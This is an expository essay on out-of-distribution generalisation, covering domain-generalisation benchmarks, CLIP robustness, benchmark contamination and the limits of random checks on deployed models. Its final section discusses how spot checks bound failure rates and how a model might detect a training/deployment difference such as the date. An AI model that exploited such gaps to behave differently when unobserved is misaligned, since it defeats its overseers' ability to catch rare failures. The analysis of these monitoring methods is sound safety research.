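Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated DomainBed's comparison for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, gave every method the same number of trials and chose settings using the training environments. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, which seems too pessimistic given the table.

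| Task | ERM | Best of eight specialised methods | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Actions in kitchens | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

The third column overstates how well the specialised methods do, since the winner was picked after the test and varies from task to task. But one method, MOOSA, had a higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of dataset and inputs that had several training environments, by 1.0 to 8.3 points. MOOSA also trains the network on exercises such as reconstructing one kind of input from another and solving jigsaw puzzles. These would probably help on new data from P as well, so its success is only weak evidence that training specifically against shift helps. On motor faults, training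 on the test environment raised accuracy by 30 points, compared with 8 for the best specialised method.

ERM loses by more when training starts from a broadly pre-trained network. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) started from a version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by finding the label that fits best. They *fine-tuned* the network (continued its training on a specific task) with data from five of DomainBed's datasets. They split the test images by how well the network matched each one to its correct label before fine-tuning.

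| Method | All images | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Parameter averaging | 73.6% | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuned on all environments | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Fine-tuning with ERM made the network six points worse than not fine-tuning it at all, presumably because it overwrote useful features. CLIPood avoids this by averaging the new parameters with the original ones and limiting how much the outputs can change. It beat ERM by 12.6 points. CORAL, the only method in the table designed to make features the same in every environment, gained nothing. Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training added 8.1 points, although it keeps ERM's loss and needs no environment labels.

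Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ERM. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) quotes a 2025 claim that a more thoroughly tuned version, ERM++, outperforms all recent methods on DomainBed. Teterwak and colleagues used the settings each method's developers recommended instead of tuning every method equally, so better tuning might have reduced ERM's deficit.

### CLIP, and whether the data explain its robustness

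These results suggest that the data a network is trained on can matter more than the training objective. The best-known case is CLIP, which Alec Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP scored 76.2% on the standard ImageNet test set without training on ImageNet, the same as a conventional network that had trained on it. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and the conventional network 25.2%. CLIP therefore had the effective robustness that earlier models lacked.

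CLIP's greater robustness to distribution shift could have come from its captions, its training loss, or the amount or variety of its data. Alex Fang and colleagues varied these factors separately in 2022 and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause. CLIP learned from internet images, which include many sketches, whereas the conventional network had learned mostly from photographs.

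Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues then removed images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and trained new CLIP models on the rest. In a 2024 paper, they removed the images most similar to the test images, until the closest remaining matches were no closer than those in ImageNet's training set. Accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's robustness. In 2025 they removed whole styles instead, and a model trained only on natural photographs lost much of CLIP's advantage on drawings and other renditions.

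The two results are compatible. Removing the closest match to a test sketch of a dog leaves thousands of other sketches, from which a network can learn how line drawings represent fur and ears. Removing every sketch takes that away. Much of CLIP's gain on sketches thus seems to come from wider coverage, which brought Q closer to the support of P. Adding snow scenes to Model A's training data would do the same, and few people would describe the result as generalising to new weather. (Whether "out-of-distribution" still has a clear meaning for such models is a separate dispute.)

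A lower R_Q is useful to the developer whichever explanation is right, but the difference between them matters when deployment contains something rare on the internet. On the poorly matched wildlife photographs in Teterwak and colleagues' study, the original network scored 4.5%, ERM 16.5% and CLIPood 19.9%, while a network fine-tuned on all the camera locations scored 83.2%.

Teterwak and colleagues also found that having a similar image in the pre-training data only weakly predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. How closely the original network matched the image to its correct label predicted it much better. They conclude that current methods mostly exploit what the network learned in pre-training. Their evidence is less decisive than it looks, because a network that closely matches an image to its correct label is usually already classifying it correctly. CLIPood also improved on the original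 network by more on the poorly matched images (9.0 points) than on the well matched ones (5.7 points), so it did learn something that generalised.

### Resisting new spurious correlations

Broad pre-training does not remove shortcuts. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for them in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers then picked out errors that seemed to result from a misleading feature. In one, the model described a person walking with ski poles as skiing. The researchers generated ten pictures with each feature and ten without it, and kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature.

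That filter is fairly lenient. If a feature had no effect and a model was right half the time, such a gap would still appear by chance in about 13% of cases. But people had already reviewed each case, which makes it less likely that many are false.

None of the 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, scored above 37.9% on the 124 original questions, where random guessing would give 40.7%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The original questions are hard by design, because GPT-4o had failed all of them. Telling the models to watch for misleading features helped, raising GPT-4o's score from 16.1% to 41.9%.

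Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on some spurious correlations protects a model against others. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on most of the cases and tested it on correlations left out of training. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 45.6% after training on the original pictures, and to 78.4% after training on the generated pictures that contained the misleading features. They take this to mean that the model learned a general skill of attending to the whole scene.

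A less favourable explanation is that the model learned to reject whichever answer looks obvious. The obvious answer was usually wrong in its training pictures, so this rule would work on new spurious correlations and fail on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues did find that overall performance fell by about 14%. Mixing in pictures where the obvious answer is correct could help separate the two explanations, since a model with the general skill should do well on both kinds of picture. The test is also small, with about 25 questions (a fifth of 124 cases). Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 27 points for a sample of that size, so the improvement to 45.6% could be luck, though the improvement to 78.4% is harder to explain by luck.

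### When to change the objective

Group DRO is most likely to help when the developer has labels for the groups that matter and cares about the worst-performing one. Sampling the groups equally is a simpler first step, and it achieved most of group DRO's gain on the image tasks that Sagawa and colleagues studied. Neither method protects against shifts within a group, such as the change from no glasses to glasses that Jo and colleagues tested on CelebA.

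When a strong spurious feature can be identified from labelled environments, balancing the data is a sensible first choice. If the data can't be balanced, IRM and similar methods may help, provided that the developer can choose their settings using another environment in which the feature relates differently to the label. When there are no known groups and no suspected shortcut, the evidence favours fine-tuning a broadly pre-trained network in a way that preserves what it has learned, and putting any remaining effort into getting labelled data from Q. Worst-group error and accuracy in new environments remain useful for evaluating the result.

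A comparison that could settle the remaining cases would have to give every method the same information and the same number of trials. Comparisons rarely do this for ERM. For example, the recent method from Kim and colleagues uses unlabelled data from deployment, so it should be compared with ERM combined with some other use of those data. Likewise, if one team chooses its settings with 200 labelled examples from Q, the ERM team should be free to train on those examples. Investigators should also train with each objective on the original data, on a balanced version and on a broader collection, to see whether its advantage remains when the data are better.

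Comparing these methods requires many more test environments than usual. If the difference between two methods varies between environments with a standard deviation of 3 points, estimating the average difference to within 1 point takes about 35 environments, and PACS has four. An objective that still beats ERM on balanced and broader data would be worth using in training. If its advantage disappears, developers can keep it as an evaluation measure and focus on the data.

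## What counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on web-scale data?

Model A's developer could list what the training photographs showed, so it was easy to tell that snow was missing. A large language model learns from much of the public web, and its developer often keeps the training data secret. Its training also has several stages, such as predicting the next word of web text, imitating good answers and practising tasks for a reward. Each stage has its own distribution, and it is not obvious which should count as P.

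The web is so varied that almost any short request might appear on it with some tiny probability, so hardly anything lies strictly outside the support of P. It is more useful to ask whether the training data contain enough similar material, which requires a definition of "similar".

### Four meanings of the term

In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise the standard definition, under which any difference between P and Q makes data OOD. Two successive weeks of photographs from one street camera never follow exactly the same distribution, so on this definition nearly everything is OOD. The definition is also little help in judging single examples. If half of Model A's deployment photographs were taken at night, the deployment data count as OOD, even though a tenth of its training photographs were taken at night too.

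Farquhar and Gal worry that people will believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They distinguish four types of OOD data, and the table gives a plain reading of each name.

| Type of distribution | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Examples from P after some alteration | Photographs with added blur |
| Related | A different source that has much in common with P | X-rays from another hospital |
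| Complement | What P leaves out | An aeroplane shown to a model that knows only cats and dogs |
| Synthetic | Examples that someone generated artificially | Pictures from an image generator |

Success with one type of out-of-distribution input may not predict success with another. Training on blurred photographs should help with blurred photographs, but a cat-and-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, so the best it can do is decline to answer. *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) tests for both situations. It adds blur, noise, snow and brightness at the highest intensity to photographs, and generates new pictures of ImageNet's classes. In some of its tests, a program must flag every altered image, and in others only those the model gets wrong.

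The definition would be less urgent if a program could flag any OOD input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that some existing detectors measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training data, and others measure how unsure the model is about the label, rather than whether the input is OOD. For example, a model trained to tell dogs from cats may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane shares the features the model uses to distinguish them. The model may also be unsure about a blurry cat drawn from P.

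Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to detect pictures of dogs as out-of-distribution (OOD). The detector rated a random dog picture as more unusual than a random picture of a known class only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Choosing the features that best revealed one kind of OOD image made other kinds harder to detect, so a developer can't choose features well without knowing in advance what the new images will be. Larger models and more training data did not remove the difficulty.

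### Interpolation and extrapolation

Another approach defines novelty geometrically. The *convex hull* of a set of points contains every weighted average of them. If the points are pins in a board, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting inside the hull is *interpolation*, and predicting outside it is *extrapolation*. Critics often say that neural networks can only interpolate.

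Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that this criticism can't be literally true. They cite a theorem that if points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions, then as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. That threshold is about 670,000 points for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The ImageNet images in their study have 150,528 dimensions.

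Real images are not spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three image collections. They used the internal features of a pre-trained network, where interpolation might seem more likely. With 10 of the 512 features, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

Images may depend on few underlying variables, but whether a new image falls inside the convex hull of the training images depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Points on a circle, for example, depend on one variable, the angle, but the smallest flat space that contains them has two dimensions. Any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon formed by the training points, even if there is a training point at every degree and the model's task is easy.

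New examples from P therefore usually lie outside the hull, so "OOD" cannot mean "outside the hull". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same observation about i.i.d. data. Hoeffding's margin of error is unaffected because its proof does not involve the hull.

An example just outside the hull and one far away both count as extrapolation, so the result does not show that networks can handle any new input. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as "significant yet limited". The distance from the training data can matter a great deal, even with a single input variable. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small network on the curve x² between −1 and 4. Networks of this common type produce curves made of straight pieces, and the last piece continues forever. If its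 slope matches the curve's slope at 4, the network predicts 24 at x = 5, where the right answer is 25, and 64 at x = 10, where the right answer is 100.

### Degrees and directions of novelty

An input can differ from the training data in which features change as well as in how much they change. One neural network researcher gives the example of a network that learns to recognise forks from photographs, taken from above, of metal forks with three and five tines.

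| Test picture | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|
| A training fork under slightly different light | In-distribution |
| A fork with four tines | In a gap between known cases |
| A fork with six tines | Beyond the known cases in one respect |
| A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table | Beyond them in several respects |

Only the first picture would come from a random split. The other three differ greatly in difficulty. A network that has learned that forks have a handle and tines should easily recognise the four-tined fork. Even people may be unsure whether the six-tined object is a fork, so the developer has to decide the right answer before testing.

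We can make the table because we know which properties of forks matter and can count the tines. Nobody knows the corresponding dimensions for a language model's input. The order of words in a dictionary is unrelated to their meaning, and changing one word can leave the meaning of a request the same or reverse it. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) says that a mathematical description of OOD data for natural language "remains elusive". A developer could measure how improbable a text is under the model, but defining OOD this way would be circular, because a text would count as OOD whenever it was unfamiliar to the model.

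Ordinary test loss does not show how a model handles unfamiliar text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* that two language models can have the same test loss and behave very differently. Suppose every training text is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as "aaabbb". Given the prompt "baa", which never occurs in training, one model adds a "b" to make the numbers equal, and another stops at once. Both models can assign the right probability to every training text, so they have the same loss on any held-out set from the training distribution.

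This matters even when the losses are only nearly equal, because failures on very rare requests hardly change an average. Reizinger and colleagues apply the argument to three abilities that people value in language models: extending a rule to new prompts, learning from examples in the prompt, and adapting well to further training. Since the held-out loss doesn't determine any of them, a developer who cares about them has to test them directly. The argument shows that such differences are possible, but not how often two well-trained models differ in practice.

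### Testing on novel tasks instead

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, go further and call the i.i.d. assumption "broken beyond repair" for evaluating generative AI. They want to test whether a model can handle tasks that were not in its training data. They argue that such a test should exclude anything too similar to the training data, so the evaluator should not try to draw both from one distribution. They picture a small ring around each training example, with no test example allowed inside any ring.

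They give two further reasons. A chatbot's answers depend on its earlier answers in the same conversation, so they are not independent. And the space of possible texts is so large that testing whether two samples come from the same distribution is arguably meaningless.

These arguments count against a random split of the training data, but less against i.i.d. sampling in general. A company can still sample conversations at random from actual use and treat each whole conversation as one example, as with the ten images per patient. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge the view that real deployment tasks may be the most valid test, but reply that the field would lose shared knowledge if every company evaluated models only by its own criteria.

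A novelty score also measures something different from average accuracy across users' requests. Suppose a model is right on 90% of familiar requests and 40% of novel ones, and 5% of requests are novel. Its average accuracy is 87.5%, while its accuracy on a test of only novel tasks is 40%. The second figure is more useful to someone planning to give the model new kinds of work. But to calculate it, the evaluator has to choose the size of the rings and a way to measure distance between texts, which is the same problem that made "OOD" hard to define.

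The practical part of the proposal concerns *leakage*, which occurs when a model can use information about the test that it should not have. Leakage is called *contamination* when the test itself appears in the training data. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they tested had learned detailed contents of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. In a subtler leak, the organisers of a competition to find artificial signals in radio-telescope data had processed the files in order of their labels, so competitors could read the answers from the timestamps.

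One paper's rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked once anyone has published it or sent it over the internet to a model. Under this rule a test can be used only once, which makes results hard to reproduce. Competitions avoid the problem by evaluating many models at the same time on data that did not exist during training. In one, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of proteins that laboratories had not yet studied, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at Kaggle, a competition platform, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the method doesn't depend on any one platform.

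### Contamination in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model tries to repair the code, and automatic tests check the repair. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report these findings.

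That makes at least 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the collection. The true share may be higher, since the auditors did not examine the other 362 problems. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so nobody can correct a published score without knowing the size of both effects. If a test accepts only the project's original repair, a model that remembers that repair will pass while a more capable model that writes a different correct repair will fail, so a high score on the faulty problems may reflect memorisation.

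A competition called the Konwinski Prize avoids contamination by freezing the submitted models for three months and then testing them on problems that programmers reported during that time. This does not prevent faulty tests, so someone still has to read the tests to find the faulty ones.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to September 2026

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for novelty. It puts an AI agent into small game-like environments, where the agent must work out the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The table gives scores from the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and from its later pages *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

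| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Release in March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A *harness* is the software that passes observations to a model, manages its context and carries out its actions. The last two rows show scores for the same model on the same day. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and the foundation uses its score to compare models. With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, the model scored 37 points higher. OpenAI writes in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3", which is true only of the higher score.

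The 99.9% figure is more relevant to someone who will use GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own context features, while someone comparing companies needs the 62.7%. Both scores measure the model and harness together, so a claim that a task is beyond a model may be out of date as soon as someone improves the harness.

Even on the Standard harness, the best score rose by more than 60 points in about six months, which shows that such environments are not out of reach for language models. The reason for the rise is less clear. Models may have become better at exploring unfamiliar environments in general. Developers may also have trained them on many environments of the same kind, because the format has been public since March. Such training would make the benchmark less novel to the models even if no test environment leaked.

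The foundation does not publish its test environments, but an evaluator must send them over the internet to test a company's model. Sculley and colleagues' rule of thumb counts this as a leak. The rule is deliberately strict, and a company that receives a test has not necessarily trained on it, but an outsider cannot tell whether it has without information about the training data.

### Chain-of-thought reasoning in an artificial language

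Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by creating all the training data themselves. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* to study *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. *Rotate* moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. *Shift* moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the model writes the result of each step.

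| Test condition | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Fully correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | rotate–rotate | rotate–rotate | 100% |
| New combination | rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One new operation | rotate–rotate | rotate–shift | 0% |
| Only new operations | rotate–rotate | shift–shift | 0% |

The models also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four. They often added or removed letters, which made their reasoning the usual length. Zhao and colleagues found similar patterns in models of many sizes, and in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two existing models that they trained further on the artificial data. They conclude that what looks like structured reasoning can be a "mirage" that comes from patterns in the training data.

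The last two rows of the table are weak evidence for this. If a model's training data included no examples of a shift, even strong reasoning ability would not make up for the missing definition, and a person in the same position would also score zero.

The new combination is a fairer test because the model was trained on both operations. It carried out the first shift correctly 100% of the time, but its final answer was almost always wrong. This may be because every training example that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model that had learned "after a shift, always rotate" would make no training errors, and neither would one that read the second instruction each time. As in the example from Reizinger and colleagues' argument, the training loss does not favour the rule of reading the second instruction. With only two operations and three of the four possible pairs in training,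 the models had little need to learn a general method of combining steps.

A language model trained on the web sees thousands of operations in many combinations, so a narrow rule of this kind would usually cause errors during training. The experiment does not show how much variety is enough. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language may not capture the richness of real text, and that nobody outside the company that trained a commercial model can measure how far a test is from its training data. Their further training of LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B does not fully answer the objection, because the new data were just as narrow.

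In one of their experiments, models trained only on rotate–shift got every answer right on shift–rotate but wrote the wrong steps every time. Rotating and shifting give the same result in either order (APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways), so the models could solve the new problem with the old procedure. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have recorded perfect OOD accuracy.

The failures were also easy to repair. The models quickly learned the unseen pair when Zhao and colleagues added examples of it amounting to about 0.015% of the total data. That would be about 70 examples in a dataset containing each of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings once.

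### Is covering a task as good as generalising to it?

If 70 examples are enough to turn a failure into a success, the dispute over whether a model "really" generalises may matter little in practice, because a developer can find out what users want and add it to the training data. Results from image models also give this view some support, since CLIP's advantage on drawings shrank when researchers removed drawings from its training data. A user whose task is covered by the training data gets the same result whether or not the model "really" generalises.

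The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, accepts much of this. Developers no longer need the test questions to raise a benchmark score, because they can create similar training data from a description of the kind of question. But the number of kinds that someone could describe grows combinatorially, and people want new things from a model as soon as it masters the old ones.

In the artificial language, 50 operations and four steps give 6.25 million possible sequences, so covering each one with 70 examples would take about 440 million examples. A model that had learned the 50 operations and how to combine them would need only enough data to learn those things, and could then handle sequences missing from its training data. Covering tasks is sensible when the list of tasks is short and stable, but the amount of data needed grows quickly when users combine tasks freely.

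Rocha and colleagues object for a different reason, claiming that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when its internal calculation has the same structure as the process that produced the data. In one of their experiments, raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 reduced a small network's error on the curve x² from 0.399 to 0.052. The network approximates the curve with straight pieces, and more data helped it place them better, but no number of points between −1 and 4 would make it keep curving beyond 4.

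Rocha and colleagues' criterion is stricter than most users need. They say they are concerned with exactness rather than accuracy, and a prediction of 24 instead of 25 may be good enough. The criterion matters more when small errors build up over many steps, or when a task is far from anything in training. It also does not settle whether a large language model has learned the right structure for a particular task, since a network can in principle learn to carry out an exact procedure.

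Another weakness of the deflationary view concerns how people use test scores. A school examination samples a few topics because a pupil who knows those probably knows the others. If a developer has trained a model specifically on the sampled topics, the score is accurate for those topics but is much weaker evidence about the rest. A buyer who takes a benchmark score as evidence of ability on tasks outside the benchmark is relying on generalisation, whether or not the developer thinks it matters.

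Investigators would need the training data from every stage, including synthetic data and practice environments, to decide between the two explanations for a given ability. They could count the training examples similar to each test task and see whether accuracy falls as the count does. With 1,000 tasks that have close matches and 1,000 that have none, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points for each group's accuracy at 95% confidence. A company could let outside auditors run this search without publishing the data.

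Lower accuracy on tasks that are rare on the web would not be conclusive, because those tasks may also be harder. Stronger evidence would come from training two models on the same data, but with a whole family of tasks removed from the second model's set. Suppose the first model scores 90% on that family, the second scores 80%, and a model with no relevant skill would score 20%. The second model then achieves six-sevenths of the first model's gain over the unskilled one without having trained on any of those tasks. If the second model scored 25%, nearly all of the gain would depend on having those tasks in the training data.

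Retraining the largest models with data removed would cost too much, so investigators would have to use a series of smaller ones and check whether the effect of the removal shrinks or grows with model size. Leaving out chess but keeping other board games is a milder test than leaving out every game, and the search for data to remove can easily miss translations or paraphrases of a task. Investigators should therefore remove different amounts, from near-copies of the test to whole subjects. The result would be a curve of accuracy against distance from the training data, which a developer could use without first settling where "out-of-distribution" begins.

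## Can random checks in deployment guard against rare or deliberate failures?

Developers can check a model's answers without knowing how far the requests lie from its training data. Grading a random sample of answers from real use gives an estimate of the model's average error, within the usual sampling margin, whatever data the model learned from. Since 2020, researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have debated how much safety such checks can provide.

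### Christiano, Hubinger and Shah

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) considered a developer with several years of answered questions and a new set of questions about the coming years. Ordinary training fits a network to the old set and applies it to the new one, so the network's inductive bias determines how it extrapolates. Christiano suggested that people forecast the answers to a random sample of the new questions, and that a network trained on those forecasts answer the rest. People then generalise from the old questions to the new ones, and the network only has to handle more examples from the distribution it trained on.

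This does not work if the old data are too extensive for anyone to read. Christiano's remedy is to search for a background text Z, perhaps a few pages of assumptions and estimates, that a forecaster can take as given. The search tries to

maximise over Z: log Prior(Z) + the sum over old examples (x, y) of log f(y | x, Z).

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the text Z on its own. The network f predicts the probability that a person who accepted Z would give to the answer y. The best text is therefore believable and would have led its readers to good forecasts in the past. Christiano listed serious obstacles. For example, finding Z might be much harder than fitting a network directly.

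Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, liked the proposal but disagreed about why it helps. He agreed that inductive bias decides how a model behaves outside its training distribution, but he doubted that training and deployment data can ever have exactly the same distribution, because a model might detect a difference, such as the date. He thought the proposal helps through *verifiability*, because someone can compare any answer with the one a person using Z would give. Doing this at random gives a representative sample of the model's average behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs.

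Rohin Shah asked how random checks differed from using an ordinary validation set. When deployment inputs are chosen at random for checking, the checked and unchecked inputs have the same distribution, so the usual i.i.d. theorem applies. Hubinger accepted that the guarantee depends on the match between validation and deployment data. Shah added that training data should still resemble validation data, because that makes the validation score high. They agreed that training data should match validation data for capability, and that validation data should match deployment data for safety.

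For example, if half of Model A's deployment photographs show night scenes, random checks will correctly show an error rate near 11%. To reduce that rate, the developer would have to change the model, perhaps by adding night photographs to the training data.

Shah's description seems better because it needs no new concept and makes clear what has to match. Shah and Hubinger also discussed a less laborious check, having a person read the model's justification instead of working out the answer independently. Shah pointed out that this assumes people are convinced only by correct answers, and Hubinger shared the concern.

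In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo raised a different problem, that of catastrophic failures too rare to appear in training. If training uses N human answers and deployment brings 10N more questions from the same pool, a model that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) per question has about a 10% chance of giving one during training and a 63% chance of giving one in deployment. Christiano agreed that his scheme controls only the average quality of answers, and that these rare failures need a separate remedy.

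### Three thousand clean checks

If a model fails at rate p, the chance that n independent checks all find no failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 clean checks, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. The Hoeffding margin for the same sample is 2.5 percentage points.

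Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes its use for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and cautions that their absence does not show that the drug doesn't cause them. The rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 checks involve requests in Welsh, the bound for those requests is 1%.

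| Clean checks | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this rate allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A company might accept 1,000 badly worded emails in a million, but not 1,000 deleted databases. To keep the chance of a failure in a million uses below 5%, the failure rate has to be under about one in 20 million. Showing that would take about 58 million random checks without finding a failure, so it would take less work to check all million answers before anyone acts on them.

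The bound also assumes that checkers notice every failure. If they miss half, 3,000 clean checks only bound the failure rate at 0.2%. The bound applies only to the requests users were sending at the time of the checks. If someone finds an input that makes the model fail and sends it repeatedly, the failure rate can be much higher the next day.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Whether a bound on the average is enough depends on how much harm one failure can do. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the distribution changes, the model may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the losses add up to much.

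He states this as a bound like those in online learning. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can gain or lose, k the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from the latest data, and T the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a model that does what its developers intend, to be at most proportional to

ρ × k × √T.

Suppose k is 10, T is a million, and the constant of proportionality is 1. If a bad decision costs at most £1, the total loss is at most £10,000, or an average of a penny per decision. If a bad decision can cost £10 million, the bound rises to £100 billion, which is too high to be reassuring.

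Proofs of such bounds cover only convex (bowl-shaped) losses, though Christiano argues informally that neural networks should behave similarly. The argument also needs a good way to score each decision, but the effects of some decisions take years to appear. Christiano warns that low stakes do not make a situation safe, because things could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand.

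In a *high-stakes* setting, a single failure can be catastrophic, so good average performance is not enough. The developer can sometimes lower the stakes without changing the model. For example, if an agent that tidies a company's files can delete them permanently, making every deletion reversible for 30 days would make the stakes much lower.

For settings where the stakes remain high, *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) proposed generating examples that make the model fail and training on them. This can find failures that random sampling would miss, but some may remain even when the search finds none. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly enough.

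### Estimating failures that no test has produced

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a question that got a safe answer once may get a harmful one on another attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test question by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities to a larger number of questions.

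Their method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probabilities falls by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the factor is 0.75. The developer measures the first two rows with 1,000 test questions and forecasts the other two.

| Riskiest one in | −ln(probability) | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
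| 100 questions | 12 | 0.0006% |
| 1,000 questions | 9 | 0.012% |
| 10,000 questions | 6.75 | 0.12% |
| 100,000 questions | 5.06 | 0.63% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly produce no failures. But the riskiest of 100,000 questions is forecast to produce a failure about once in every 160 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this test, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the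 time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the questions.

This extrapolation is better than treating a test with no failures as proof of safety, but the method fits its line to only the ten riskiest test questions. It also assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution. If a failure depends on something that no test question contains, its measured probability may show no trend to extrapolate.

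In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also raise the possibility of sampling risky requests more heavily and correcting for this afterwards with importance weights. Suppose that all of a model's failures occur in the 1% of requests that involve deleting data. If 30,000 checks of those requests find no failures, the failure rate among them is at most 0.01%, so the overall rate is at most one in a million. Randomly checking all requests would take three million checks to establish the same bound. The smaller sample is enough only if the other 99% of requests contain no failures, which the 30,000 checks do not test.

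### CoinRun and emergent misalignment

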